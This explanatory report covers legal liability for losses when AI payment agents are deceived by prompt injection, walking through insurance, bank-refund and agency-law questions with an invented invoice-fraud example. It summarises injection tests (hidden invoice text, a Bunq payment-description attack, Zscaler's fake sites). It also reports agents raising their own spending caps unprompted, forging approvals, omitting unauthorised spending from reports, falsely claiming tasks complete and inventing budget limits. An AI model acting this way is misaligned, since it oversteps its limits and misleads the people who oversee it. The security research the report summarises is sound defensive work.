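# Who bears the loss when an AI agent is deceived: causation in insurance, payment and liability law

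## Who can be left with the loss when an AI agent is deceived

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that takes actions, such as making payments, without a person approving each one. Businesses use agents to settle invoices, order stock and move funds, and shoppers have begun to let them buy things. An agent's actions depend on the text it reads, including emails, web pages and bills from strangers. Fraudsters exploit this through prompt injection, in which they plant text that the agent wrongly treats as instructions. If the instruction is to pay someone, money can leave a company's account without anyone at the company approving the payment.

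American courts have dealt with an older version of this problem. In social engineering fraud, the fraudster deceives someone into acting rather than breaking into a system. Companies and their insurers have litigated for years over whether an employee's decision to send the money breaks the link between the fraud and the loss. With an AI agent, software takes the employee's place, and the dispute also involves the companies that made the software, which have no counterpart in most of the older cases.

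### The running example

A distributor uses an AI agent to check and pay suppliers' invoices. The agent may pay invoices of up to $500,000 on its own. A fraudster sends an invoice in a real supplier's name, with hidden text that gives new bank details. The agent pays $480,000 into the fraudster's account. The distributor's bank recalls $60,000, leaving a loss of $420,000.

The loss is the $420,000 that bought nothing. The distributor still owes the real supplier, but paying that bill does not increase the loss, because the distributor owed the money anyway. The payment was within the agent's limit, and the fraudster never broke into the bank's systems or the distributor's.

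The example is invented. RUSI's *AI is Becoming a Fraud Intermediary. Are Payment Rules Ready?*, a December 2026 commentary from the British defence and security think tank, contains a nearly identical hypothetical. In it, a very small business uses an agent to settle invoices under £1,000, and hidden text leads the agent to pay a fraudster's account.

### The parties

The fraudster is indisputably liable for the whole loss, but that seldom helps the distributor. To collect, it would have to identify the fraudster, find a court with jurisdiction over them, and locate assets worth seizing. Fraudsters of this kind commonly receive the money in an account opened by a recruit or with a stolen identity, then move it on quickly, often abroad. The account may be empty by the time the real supplier calls about its overdue bill. Any recovery tends to come early, through a recall like the one that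 saved $60,000 here. A conviction years later may produce a repayment order against someone who has already spent the money. So the dispute is among the parties who can be found and can pay.

The deployer is the business or person that puts the agent to work and gives it authority. In the example, this is the distributor. The distributor bears the loss at first because the money is missing from its account. Anyone else pays only if the distributor can point to a contract or a rule of law that moves the loss to them.

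Two kinds of company supply the agent. The developer makes the underlying AI model, and the agent vendor builds a working agent and sells it. One firm can be both. *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* (Rosanes, 2026) reports an industry study predicting that the business using the agent will blame the developer's system, and that the developer will answer that the customer set the agent up badly or gave it too much access. In the example, the distributor could argue that the agent obeyed a sentence in a bill, and the other side could argue that the distributor had let it spend half a million dollars without further review.

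The bank that carried out the payment may know very little about what the agent was supposed to do. According to *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers' Instructions* (2026), a report from a banking conference by the payments news site PYMNTS, a bank may see what a shopping agent spent without seeing what the shopper authorised.

The loss can also fall on the insurer, which did nothing to cause it and is involved only because it sold a policy. That policy is often vague about AI agents. The study Rosanes reports found that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to agents may sit in conventional policies that were never designed for them. Much of this is "silent" cover, where the wording neither includes nor excludes the risk. The study comes from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which certifies and insures agents and so has a commercial interest in the subject.

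The agent itself is missing from the list because it cannot be a defendant. Under existing US law, software that moves money cannot bear legal responsibility when something goes wrong, according to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Can Move Money, But They Can't Pay for Their Mistakes* (2026). The word "agent" can mislead here, because in law an agent is ordinarily a person who acts for someone else, the principal, and owes that principal loyalty and care. A human bookkeeper who betrayed those duties would be worth suing, at least in theory. Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra write in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) that an AI agent cannot owe anything, so any such duty has to fall on a company or a person.

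### Five terms for cause

Arguments about who pays are very often arguments about what caused the loss, and lawyers use several terms that ordinary speech runs together.

A **but-for cause** is an event without which the loss would not have happened. If a neighbour leaves a bath running and your ceiling comes down, the running bath is a but-for cause, but so is your decision to rent the flat underneath. The test counts far too many things as causes. In the running example, the but-for causes include the hidden text, the distributor's decision to buy an agent, the $500,000 limit, the vendor's design and the bank's execution of the payment.

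A **proximate cause** is a cause that the law treats as close enough to the loss to carry responsibility for it. A driver who jumps a red light is the proximate cause of a cyclist's broken leg, but probably not of the cyclist's brother missing a job interview while visiting the hospital. Courts commonly ask what was foreseeable, and how broadly they frame that question matters a good deal with AI agents. Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, points out that a developer cannot predict which particular error a model will make, and a user cannot predict which path an agent will take to carry out a loose instruction. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, argue in effect that nobody needs to predict these details, because foreseeability attaches to the kind of harm and not to the precise way it comes about. They add that deployers ought already to know from published incidents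 that agents can act without authorisation. Yao accepts that this general foresight can help to establish a duty of care, but objects that it gives a court no way to divide the fault among several parties who could all foresee the same thing.

An **intervening act** is an act by someone or something else that comes between the first wrong and the loss. If a decorator goes to lunch leaving your front door open and a thief walks in, the theft is the intervening act. Calling it that doesn't settle whether the decorator is liable. The decorator may well be, because the main reason for shutting a front door is to keep thieves out.

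A **superseding cause** is an intervening act that relieves the earlier wrongdoer of liability for the later harm. If a mechanic's bad repair strands you at the roadside and a stranger with a grudge deliberately rams your parked car, the mechanic pays for the tow but not for the collision damage. Two acts in the running example could be superseding causes: the fraudster's crime, which came after any carelessness in building and configuring the agent, and the agent's payment, which came after the crime.

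**Direct loss** is an insurance term. Many policies pay only for a loss that results "directly" from the fraud. If hail smashes a greenhouse, the broken glass is plainly a direct loss, but a policyholder and an insurer could argue about the tomatoes that die of cold a week later. Some courts treat "directly" as roughly another name for proximate cause, while others require the loss to follow immediately from the fraud, with nothing in between.

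### Three questions that people confuse

At least three bodies of law determine who bears the loss when an AI agent is deceived, and the event that counts as the cause under one may hardly matter under another.

Whether an insurer must bear the loss depends on the wording of its contract. Computer fraud cover, for example, is the part of a crime or cyber policy that pays for losses caused by fraudulent use of a computer. A court applying it to the distributor would ask whether the fraudster's invoice was such a use and whether the $420,000 loss resulted directly from it. Whether the distributor was careless to give its agent so high a limit usually matters much less, because a large part of insurance's purpose is to protect policyholders from their own carelessness. Policy wording can also create distinctions that no other branch of law would draw. In 2024 criminals used deepfake video calls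 to impersonate senior executives of Arup, a British engineering firm, and persuaded an employee in Hong Kong to send them HK$200 million, about $25 million. Rosanes writes that a claim for such a loss could involve crime, cyber and social-engineering cover, and that the parties would likely dispute whether the transfer was voluntary or fraudulent.

The second question is whether the bank must refund the money. The law first considers whether the customer authorised the payment, meaning consented to it, and the bank can owe a refund even if it was not careless. The British rules fit agents badly. As RUSI describes them, one route to a refund covers payments the customer did not authorise, but a bank can object that the business knowingly gave its agent authority to pay. Another covers payments that a fraudster deceived the customer into making, but it does not explicitly address cases where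 the fraudster deceived the customer's software.

American banks are trying to decide by contract who bears the loss. *AI Banking Liability* (The Korea Daily, 2026) describes major banks rewriting their terms to make customers fully liable for AI assistants' incorrect transfers. *Major Banks Warn Customers Could Be Liable For AI Mistakes* (Michelle, 2026) says only that banks are warning customers that they could bear the cost. Some payment rules override a bank's terms, even when the customer has signed them.

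The third question is who was at fault, and it is the only one of the three that depends on everyone's conduct. The distributor's high limit is relevant here, as is whatever the vendor and the developer did or failed to do about hidden instructions. Several parties can each bear a share of the fault. Yao notes that a California statute, AB 316, bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from pleading its autonomy as a standalone defence.

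The answers can differ without contradicting each other. A distributor may be fully insured even though it was careless, and its bank may owe it nothing even if it did nothing wrong. The questions can also arise in a different order, because an insurer that pays a claim acquires the right to bring the insured's claims against others, which lawyers call subrogation. The insurer may pay the distributor without asking who was careless and then sue the agent vendor in a case that may depend entirely on that question.

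### What courts have ruled so far

No court appears to have decided who bears the loss when someone deceives an AI agent. Darapaneni and colleagues surveyed the law in October 2026, mainly in India but also in Europe and the United States, and wrote that no court had ruled on an agent's act as such. They therefore used a hypothetical case in which a poisoned attachment deceives a government's AI agent into paying a 5,000-rupee refund to the wrong person. They think a court would probably treat the agent as the deployer's instrument and hold the deployer bound by its acts, but they say no legal regime yet apportions responsibility among the chain of companies behind an agent. No later ruling on a deceived agent had come to light by early December.

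Their statement needs one qualification. On August 4, 2026, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, held that when an AI assistant browsed Amazon for a user, the user had accessed the site, not Perplexity, the AI company that makes the assistant. The assistant is part of Perplexity's web browser, Comet, and can shop on a user's behalf. Amazon had sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal anti-hacking statute, and in March 2026 won a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that holds while a case proceeds. According to the law firm ZwillGen's *Web Scraping Digest* (2026), the assistant took screenshots on the user's computer and sent them to Perplexity's servers, which sent back instructions on how to navigate Amazon's site. Amazon argued that these instructions made the visits Perplexity's own. The Ninth Circuit disagreed and lifted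 the injunction, calling the assistant "a tool, not a person" and reasoning that the user's browser had communicated with Amazon's computers.

The ruling is not enough to show that the distributor, by using the agent as a tool, made the payment much as if it had typed in the account number itself. The judges were interpreting an anti-hacking statute, on an early record, in a case where no fraudster had misled the assistant. They noted how little case law there was about responsibility for AI agents. They also left open whether a company with more control over its agent might itself be the one accessing a site, and they did not decide whether it could be liable in tort, the law of civil wrongs that includes negligence. According to PYMNTS's *A Court Just Decided Your AI Browser Isn't a Hacker* (2026), the court disclaimed any "new legal regime governing agentic AI". On August 18, Amazon asked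 the full Ninth Circuit to rehear the case, as FindLaw, a legal information site, reported.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal rejected the airline's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. In *Mobley v. Workday* (2024), a federal court in California let a claim proceed on the theory that a company selling AI screening of job applicants had acted as the employer's agent. Blycha and colleagues cite both as authority on who answers for an automated system, and *Moffatt* does rule out blaming the software. But neither case involved software that an outsider had tricked.

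The largest pending case has the same limitation. On November 16, 2026, California sued OpenAI, alleging that it developed and tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards. The suit follows an incident in which some 700 AI agents allegedly attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI's Agents Broke Out, and California Sent the Bill* (2026). The suit may produce law on what precautions a developer owes to outsiders. But the allegations have not been tested in court, and they concern agents that did harm during a developer's own testing without a fraudster instructing them.

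Some losses will never produce a ruling. Yao, citing a newspaper report, describes how Sebastian Heyneman asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot or some meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. He woke to find that it had agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. Heyneman could not pay, the organisers threatened to bar him, and he eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend.

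## Establishing how the agent was deceived

The insurer, the bank and the court will apply different tests to decide who bears the distributor's $420,000 loss, but each needs a complete account of events from the fraudster's invoice to the payment. The account must also identify the kind of deception, or establish that there was none, because a rule about stolen passwords may not cover a false statement on an invoice.

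### The records to collect

In the running example, the fraudster emails the invoice and the distributor's mail system accepts it. Software extracts the text from the file and passes it to the AI model along with the agent's standing instructions. The model then produces a tool call, which is a structured request to another program. This one requests a payment of $480,000 into a given account. The payment program compares the amount with the $500,000 limit and sends the order to the bank, which moves the money.

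The record of what the agent read is the easiest to lose. The distributor should keep both the original invoice and the text that the software extracted from it, since a clerk who opens the file sees an ordinary bill and may never notice the hidden bank details. The agent may also have read earlier emails, web pages or notes saved from previous tasks. Some of these can change, so a copy made a week after the theft may not match what the agent read. In OpenClaw, an open-source agent framework, an agent can rewrite its own memory files and even its operating instructions, as Shapira, Wendler and colleagues explain in *Agents of Chaos* (2026).

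The distributor also needs a full list of the agent's permissions, because the spending limit alone may not show how much the agent could spend. In *I-HITL*, Breckenridge, Vilardell and colleagues (2026) tested a cryptocurrency wallet that the company Circle makes for agents. The wallet's owner sets a spending limit, and raising it requires a passcode that Circle emails to the owner. An agent that can read the owner's email can therefore raise its own limit. So the list should cover mailboxes, stored passwords and logged-in browser sessions as well as the limit.

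The tool calls also matter because they show what the agent did, rather than what it said it did. The approval records matter too, and should show who approved what, when, and how the request was worded on their screen. The model version and settings matter because a vendor can change a product's underlying model without changing the product's name. The settings include the temperature, which controls how random the model's output is.

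Probably no single company holds all of this. The distributor has the emails, the vendor may have the tool calls, the developer may have the model's inputs and outputs, and the bank has the payment order. Companies often delete logs on a schedule, so as soon as the theft is discovered, the distributor's lawyer should ask all four to preserve their records.

### Sorting the case

An investigator who has the records can place the loss in one of five groups. The table gives a version of the running example for each group.

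| Kind of case | What happened | Record most likely to show it |
|---|---|---|
| False facts in ordinary content | The invoice openly states, falsely, that the supplier has changed banks | The invoice, compared with the supplier's details on file |
| Hidden instructions | Text that a human reader would not see tells the agent to pay a new account | The extracted text, compared with the page a person sees |
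| Compromised account or tool | The fraudster logs in to the agent's control panel and orders the payment | Login records and the origin of the command |
| Persuasive stranger | Someone posing as the finance director emails the agent until it pays | The correspondence, with the senders' real addresses |
| The agent's own error | A genuine supplier bills $48,000 and the agent pays $480,000 | The tool call, compared with the genuine invoice |

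Security researchers often call both hidden instructions and a stranger's emails prompt injection, and both work in much the same way. The difference still matters in a dispute about loss because a clerk could have spotted the stranger by looking through the mailbox, but could have read the invoice twice and missed the hidden text.

A case counts as a compromised account or tool only if the agent takes its orders from that account or tool. In July 2026 the security firm Manifold showed that any extension installed in a user's browser could set off tasks in Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser assistant, by imitating the user's click. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the assistant would then read the user's email and calendar. Nobody had to mislead the model, because the software around it did not check whether the click was real. The case would be different if a fraudster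 broke into the supplier's mailbox and sent a false invoice from there. The account would be hacked, but the distributor's agent would be reading false facts in a message from a genuine address, not taking orders from the account.

What looks like account theft can also begin with the agent giving away its credentials. *Phishing the agent* (Daly, 2026) describes an agent running on an "uncensored" model, one without the usual refusals. When a form on a mock website asked for an email address, the agent also supplied its password and access keys. If a fraudster later used those credentials, the login records would show an intruder, but investigators would need older records to learn how the intruder got in.

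An agent can cause a loss through its own error, without anyone deceiving it. In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the production databases and backups of a company called PocketOS in nine seconds. Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (2026) reports that the agent used an access token with too many permissions, and that no attack or malware was involved. PocketOS could hardly claim for fraud, even though the loss resembled sabotage.

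One loss can also belong to two groups. Suppose the distributor had set a limit of $100,000, and the agent raised it without anyone's encouragement to pay the fraudster's $480,000 invoice. The deception explains why the agent paid the fraudster, but not why it paid more than $100,000, which was the result of its own conduct. An investigator should record the deception and the agent's conduct separately, because a policy or contract may treat them differently.

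### How easily agents are deceived

The test of Circle's wallet by researchers at Cornell Tech and Yale separates these two kinds of failure unusually well. Breckenridge and colleagues ran ten models twenty times each on three tasks, using real but tiny sums. The agent had standing instructions to treat emails as information and never as instructions.

In the first task, there was no attacker, and the agent was asked to pay three invoices that together exceeded the daily cap. Nine of the ten models fetched the passcode and raised the cap in at least one run. Only Claude Opus 5.5 never tried, and instead reported the unpaid invoices to the user. In the second task, an attacker's email encouraged the agent to raise the cap. Only seven models did so, partly because some flagged the email as a likely attack and deferred to the user. In the third task, the agent was asked only to summarise the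 inbox, which contained messages from an attacker posing as the user. Five of the ten models raised the cap and paid the attacker.

PYMNTS's *Researchers Trick AI Agents Into Transferring User Funds* (November 1, 2026) led with the figure of nine out of ten, which comes from a test in which nobody tricked the agents. The figure for deception is five out of ten. It includes any model that paid in at least one run of twenty, and the researchers had refined their messages until they found a version that worked on as many models as possible. The attack succeeded mostly against Qwen and DeepSeek models. Gemini 2.5 Flash paid once, while a newer Gemini model and the GPT and Claude models largely resisted.

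Tests on pages built by real criminals also found large differences between models. The security company Zscaler found two sets of websites aimed at agents, as Mascellino reports in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (2026). One imitated software documentation and told coding agents to buy a $3 licence key by paying a cryptocurrency wallet. Zscaler sent its own agent to the site using 26 different models, and four made the payment. The other impersonated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings. Two models judged it genuine when they had no trusted reference, but none did when Zscaler supplied the real site for comparison. The equivalent for the distributor would be to compare the bank details on an invoice with those already on file.

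Filters that look for suspicious text offer weaker protection. Bunq, a Dutch digital bank with more than 20 million customers, had such guardrails on its AI assistant when the security firm Blue41 tested it. *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant* (Vissers and Van hamme, 2026) describes how the testers sent a customer €0.02 with an instruction in the payment description. When the customer asked about recent transactions, the assistant read the description and displayed a fraudulent request to log in again, inside the bank's own app. The guardrails missed the instruction because it resembled ordinary transaction data when read in isolation. Bunq has since fixed the flaw. The test moved no other money, and a real thief would also have had to deceive the customer. An investigator who started from the customer's stolen login might never look at the two-cent payment that carried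 the instruction.

A check outside the model can work much better. *APort Vault* (Uchibeke, 2026) took 4,371 attacks from a public contest, with a $6,500 prize pool, to make a simulated bank's agent pay someone it should not, and replayed them on 14 models. On the levels where the rules allowed some recipients and forbade others, 140 of 76,842 runs (about 0.2%) paid a forbidden recipient. When a separate program compared each payment with the list of permitted recipients, none of 69,297 runs did. Uchibeke's company makes that program, but the result is easy to understand, because the program ignores the conversation and checks only where the money is going. It would have stopped the distributor's payment only if the list contained account numbers, since a list of suppliers' names would have let the payment through.

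Those 140 payments came from 24 of the contest's 790 relevant sessions, and one session accounted for 67 of them. The most productive technique was to supply a false fact, in text that looked like the result of a completed recipient check. Seven of the 14 models paid at least once because of it. An average success rate is therefore a poor guide to the danger from a fraudster who has found a method that works.

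Developers report their pre-release tests of a model in documents called system cards. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, improved most on its predecessor in resisting prompt injection. According to the technology news site The Decoder, attacks on the model as a browser agent succeeded in none of 129 test scenarios. In a more general test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers given 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated September 22, shows that model matching or outperforming Opus 5 on every injection test reported, but warns that it is more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions.

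The success rate rises sharply with the number of attempts. For the older Claude Opus 4.5, The Decoder reports a rate of 4.7% for a single strong attack, 33.6% for ten attempts and 63% for a hundred. If every attempt had the same independent 4.7% chance, the probability of at least one success would be about 38% in ten attempts and 99% in a hundred. The lower reported rates suggest that some attacks keep failing however often the attacker repeats them. Even so, a company that quotes only the single-attempt rate understates the risk from an attacker who keeps trying.

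Comparing developers is harder because they publish different measures. In March 2026 VentureBeat found that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.2 gave benchmark scores but did not show how attack success rose with repeated attempts. It also found that Google's card for Gemini 3 gave improvements over earlier models but no absolute rates. Both models are now old, but their cards may still matter in a dispute over a loss from that period. Published results also make it harder for a deployer to argue that such an attack was unforeseeable.

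### Losses outside the laboratory

The best-documented large loss from an agent holding cryptocurrency seems to have involved no deception. In February 2026, an OpenAI employee built an agent called Lobstar Wilde, gave it $50,000 and told it to make no mistakes. Days later, on February 22, the agent tried to send a small tip to a stranger on X and sent its entire holdings instead. Finder's *What happens to your money if your AI trading agent makes a mistake* (2026) puts the loss at about $250,000, a figure that comes from the agent's own account, and treats the loss as the result of the agent misreading an instruction. If the stranger had lied to get the tip, the lie would have caused only the loss of the small intended amount, and the agent's error would have caused the rest.

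The criminals behind the fake software site were trying to deceive agents and had a working way to collect the money. But Mascellino's report identifies no victim who paid, though a company might never notice a missing $3. The bunq case was a test, as were the financial attacks on an open-source agent system that Tech Brew (2025) covered in May.

Statistics on AI and fraud do not measure how often criminals deceive agents. Infosecurity Magazine cites an FBI figure of $893 million in reported US losses from AI-enabled fraud in 2025, but that figure counts fraud that criminals committed with AI's help, such as deepfake calls to employees. The shortage of public cases does not mean that losses from deceived agents are rare. Companies have little reason to publicise them, and some victims may lack the records to tell a deceived agent from a faulty one.

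### Where reconstruction fails

Records often leave out what the agent read between receiving an instruction and acting on it, which is the most important evidence for explaining a deception. Fortune (2026) gives the example of a shopper who asks an agent to find a shirt, but not to buy one, and then discovers a charge that nothing in the payment records links to the task. Finder notes that Robinhood's support staff can compare a customer's instruction with what the agent did. That comparison would reveal an unauthorised purchase like the shirt, but it would not explain how the agent was deceived if it had been.

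The AI AGENT Act, which Senator Mark Warner introduced in the US Senate on July 21, 2026, would help with this by generally requiring agents authorised to act for a user to keep real-time records of their actions. But a record of an agent's actions doesn't necessarily include what the agent read, so even a compliant record could lack the text that deceived it.

A complete approval record may not show whether the owner approved a payment. In the Circle tests, the service received a correct passcode whether the owner or the agent had entered it. Breckenridge and colleagues prove that this weakness is general. Suppose every message between a person and a payment service passes through a computer that the agent fully controls, and the person and the service have no other channel and no secret agreed in advance. The agent can then work out what the person would send to approve a payment, and send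 it. The service receives the same messages either way, so it cannot distinguish a real approval from a forged one. A security key with no screen does not solve the problem, because the person presses a button without seeing what they are approving. A separate device can solve it if it displays the payment on its own screen and signs the approval with a key that the service can trace to the device.

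Even a real approval may not be for the action the agent carries out. Pollishetty and Cargill (2026), in *Approve What, Exactly?*, point out that a request sent to someone's phone may contain the agent's description of the action instead of the action itself. A manager could approve "pay the usual supplier" while the tool call contained the fraudster's account number. Pollishetty and Cargill built a system that generates the request from the tool call and carries out only the action the person saw. In their tests it stopped every attempt to substitute a different action. But when an attacker flooded a simulated human approver with requests, the attack still succeeded 45% to 60% of the time.

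Agents do not always respond to the same invoice in the same way, so a single refusal in a courtroom demonstration proves almost nothing about whether the invoice deceived the agent earlier. An investigator may need to replay the invoice many times to reproduce the failure. If an agent is deceived in one run out of twenty, there is about a 60% chance that ten replays will all pass without incident, and it would take 59 replays to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure.

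Replays can still be useful if the investigator changes one thing at a time. Suppose an invoice printed false bank details and contained a hidden instruction to skip the usual check with the supplier. The investigator could run the agent a hundred times with the hidden instruction and a hundred times without it. If the agent paid in 80 runs with the instruction and 2 without, the instruction probably made the difference. If it paid about equally often in both, the false bank details were enough on their own.

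The comparison has to use the same model and settings, which the developer may have withdrawn by the time a case reaches court. Another model is not an adequate substitute, because an attack that defeats one model often fails against others. When Uchibeke replayed full conversations at the restricted levels, 73 attacks defeated at least one of the 14 models, but 33 of those defeated only one and none defeated more than five.

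An agent's own explanation is unreliable evidence of why it acted, even when it reads like a witness's admission. When asked why it did something, a language model generates a plausible answer from the text in its context, which by then includes the damage and often an angry question. It has no reliable access to the process that produced the earlier action. After the PocketOS deletion, the agent produced what Infosecurity Magazine calls a confession. The confession may have been accurate about the access token, and if so the token's permissions and the tool calls would confirm it.

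Agents' routine reports can also omit or misstate what the agents did. Ofonagoro (2026), in *OpenAI Agent Used Test Crypto Wallet Without Permission*, describes a research agent that spent test cryptocurrency without permission and left the spending out of its report. Shapira and colleagues had twenty researchers probe a group of agents for two weeks and recorded several cases in which an agent reported a task as complete when the system's state showed otherwise. Having another AI model review the transcript is not a safe substitute for reading the tool calls. Of the two models that Uchibeke used as judges, one caught 99.1% of the forbidden payments and the other missed 35.6%.

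Two of the runs that Breckenridge and colleagues publish in full show how much agents' reports of their own actions can vary. In one, Claude Sonnet 5 raised its spending cap, paid the invoices and told the user that it had raised the cap. In the other, Gemini 2.5 Flash raised its cap after reading the attacker's email, but in its final report it stated only that it had paid all the invoices. The tool calls record the higher cap in both runs.

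## Deciding whether the payment was authorised

The distributor's quickest way to recover its money is a refund from its own bank, but the bank usually owes nothing if the payment counts as the distributor's own act. The question of whether it does therefore comes before the slower disputes with insurers and software companies, and it has its own deadlines. The answer can also affect the insurance claim, because some policies exclude transfers made with the insured's "knowledge or consent".

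Nobody at the distributor approved the $480,000 payment. Whether the distributor still authorised it depends on attribution, which is how far the law treats an agent's acts as those of the business that deployed it.

### Attributing the agent's acts to its user

The Uniform Law Commission addressed this question for simpler software in 1999, when it drafted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every US state has adopted. The Act defines an electronic agent as a program that someone uses to start an action or respond to messages without a person reviewing each step. Two such programs can form a binding contract even if no person knew of their actions. The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 has a similar rule. In its official comments on the 1999 Act, the Commission compared the program to a tool and said that whoever uses a tool is responsible for the results. It also foresaw software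 that could act autonomously, and left courts to adapt the definition.

These statutes are of limited use to the distributor's bank because they mainly concern whether electronic contracts and records are valid. Both also largely exclude transfers governed by Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, the state law on business bank transfers. A court could borrow their comparison with a tool, but Article 4A has its own test of authority, which relies on the ordinary law of agency.

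The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit sets out how that law might apply to AI. A business gives an agent actual authority through instructions, settings and permissions, or by repeatedly letting it do a certain kind of task. Apparent authority arises when the business's conduct leads an outsider to reasonably believe that the agent may act. A business can also ratify an unauthorised act by knowingly accepting its benefits. The distributor's $500,000 limit is evidence of actual authority, and the banking credentials it gave the agent are evidence of apparent authority. The distributor has not ratified the payment if it objected as soon as it found out. The law fits AI imperfectly because a legal agent must consent to act for the principal, and software cannot consent.

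In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a tribunal reached the same result without agency law. In 2022 Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares, and it wrongly told him he could buy a ticket and claim the discount afterwards. The tribunal refused to let the airline blame the chatbot, held the airline responsible for everything on its website, and awarded Moffatt about C$650 in damages plus interest and fees.

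As Lee, Ryan and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Your AI Agent Acts on Its Own*, the decision does not bind American courts and arose from a simple consumer dispute. It also protected a customer who had relied on information from the software. The outsider who dealt with the distributor's agent was a thief, so only the bank has reliance worth protecting. California's AB 316 does not settle the matter either, because it restricts only defendants, and in a refund dispute the distributor would be the claimant.

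Gervais and Nay (2026) propose a general theory of attribution in *The Phantom Agent*, arguing that the law can attribute an AI system's acts to someone without deciding that the system has a mind or making it a legal person. Courts already attribute acts and intentions to companies, which have no minds. In agency law, a principal who delegates discretion bears the risk that the agent will use it in surprising ways. Gervais and Nay think this principle applies more strongly to AI, because the business that deploys an agent usually understands its abilities and limits better than the people it deals with.

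They ran 100 simulated negotiations over a software licence to test how surprising agents can be. The agents proposed terms that nobody had specified and invented budget ceilings to get a better price. But no outsider planted instructions. An agent that lies about its budget is still pursuing its user's aim of a low price, whereas the distributor's agent followed a thief's instruction against its user's interests. The experiment therefore supports attributing an overzealous agent's actions to its user more clearly than attributing a hijacked payment to them.

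### Whether authority to pay suppliers covers an impostor

The distributor could argue that the agent had no authority to make the payment, because it had been told to pay suppliers and the fraudster was not one. Gervais and Nay allow for this argument, because they make attribution depend on whether the software acted within its authorised scope.

The argument that deception removes authority is too broad. A human clerk who pays a convincing false invoice is still doing the job, though badly. Under American agency law, a person has actual authority if they reasonably believe, from what the principal has told them, that the principal wants them to act. A deceived clerk can therefore have authority to pay the wrong person. If deception always removed authority, banks would have to refund nearly every payment obtained by fraud, because hardly any would count as authorised.

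In *Philipp v Barclays* (2023), fraudsters had persuaded a customer to send £700,000 to accounts in the United Arab Emirates. The UK Supreme Court held that her instructions were valid despite the deception, and that the bank's basic duty was to carry them out. The court distinguished cases in which an agent gives the order. If the bank has reason to suspect that the agent is defrauding the customer, it must check that the customer really authorised the payment. It is an open question whether that duty applies when the agent is software that an outsider has deceived.

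The distributor has a stronger argument if it gave the agent narrower instructions. RUSI distinguishes authority to pay existing suppliers at verified bank details from a wider discretion to choose recipients. If the distributor had forbidden payments to any account not already on file, the agent would have broken a rule about whom it could pay. Hidden text also helps the distributor. A clerk might reasonably believe a visible notice that a supplier had changed banks, but would hardly mistake concealed text in a supplier's bill for an instruction from their employer. Because software has no beliefs, a court would probably have to ask what a reasonable person in its place would have understood.

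The distributor may still be unable to use a private instruction to the agent against a bank that never knew about it, because the bank can rely on the agent's apparent authority. Its case would be much stronger if it had given the bank a written list of permitted accounts.

### A small business under British law

In RUSI's hypothetical, hidden text deceives a very small business's agent. Suppose the invoice is for £900. Under *The Payment Services Regulations 2017*, the payment is authorised only if the business consented to it, or to a series of payments that includes it. The business can consent in advance, but only in the form and by the procedure it agreed with the bank.

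The bank would argue that the owner agreed to let the agent send payment orders and that the agent followed the procedure exactly. The business could reply that following the procedure does not prove consent, since a thief with a stolen password follows it too. The regulations support this reply, because a record that someone used the customer's credentials is not necessarily enough to prove authorisation. The business could add that it consented to a series of payments to its suppliers, which did not include this one. The bank's best answer is that the order came from the business's own software rather than from a thief.

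If the payment was unauthorised, the bank must normally refund the £900 by the end of the next business day after it learns of the problem. The business must report the payment without undue delay and within 13 months. It loses the refund if it was grossly negligent in protecting its credentials or following the bank's terms of use. Terms that ban customers from sharing credentials with outside software could therefore affect the refund, provided they are objective and proportionate. Malcolm Dowden of the law firm Pinsent Masons expects disputes to depend on how the rules on consent, terms of use and liability interact.

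A different rule could apply to some agent vendors. A regulated company that initiates payments from a customer's account must not change the payee the customer has specified. If a vendor is such a company and its agent substitutes the fraudster's account, the customer's bank must still refund the unauthorised payment, but it can recover the money from the vendor if the vendor is liable.

If the payment was authorised, the business can turn to the rules on authorised push payment (APP) fraud, in which a fraudster deceives someone into sending money. Since October 2024, banks have had to reimburse many of these losses. The Payment Systems Regulator's *Supporting the identification of APP scams and civil disputes* (2024) treats a payment diverted by a false invoice as a likely example. But the definition requires the fraudster to "manipulate, deceive or persuade a consumer" into transferring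 the money, and "consumer", which here covers charities and very small businesses, does not obviously include their software. The regulator also tells banks to consider what the consumer understood about the payment when it was made, and the business owner in RUSI's example had never seen the invoice.

The company can reply that a small business can be deceived only through whoever acts for it, so the rules must already cover a fraudster who deceives its bookkeeper. If the bank treats the AI agent's order as the company's consent, it can hardly deny that deceiving the agent deceived the company. The bank could object that software, unlike a bookkeeper, has no understanding to investigate. The company's reading fits the purpose of the rules better, but the bank could still rely on their wording to refuse the claim.

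The two routes also pay different amounts. The bank can deduct up to £100 from a reimbursement for authorised fraud, so the business might receive £800 instead of £900. The law firm Freshfields (2026) explains that the rules split the cost equally between the sending and receiving banks, up to a cap of £85,000 per claim, so each would bear £400. An information sheet from the Payment Systems Regulator (2024) lists exclusions for gross negligence, international payments and payments made through other systems. Unauthorised payments are also on the list, so the business should claim under both routes in the alternative.

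A British company the size of the distributor would be too large to claim reimbursement for a payment it was tricked into authorising. It could still argue that the payment was unauthorised, but the 2017 regulations let banks and larger businesses agree to drop some protections, including the rule on what the bank must prove.

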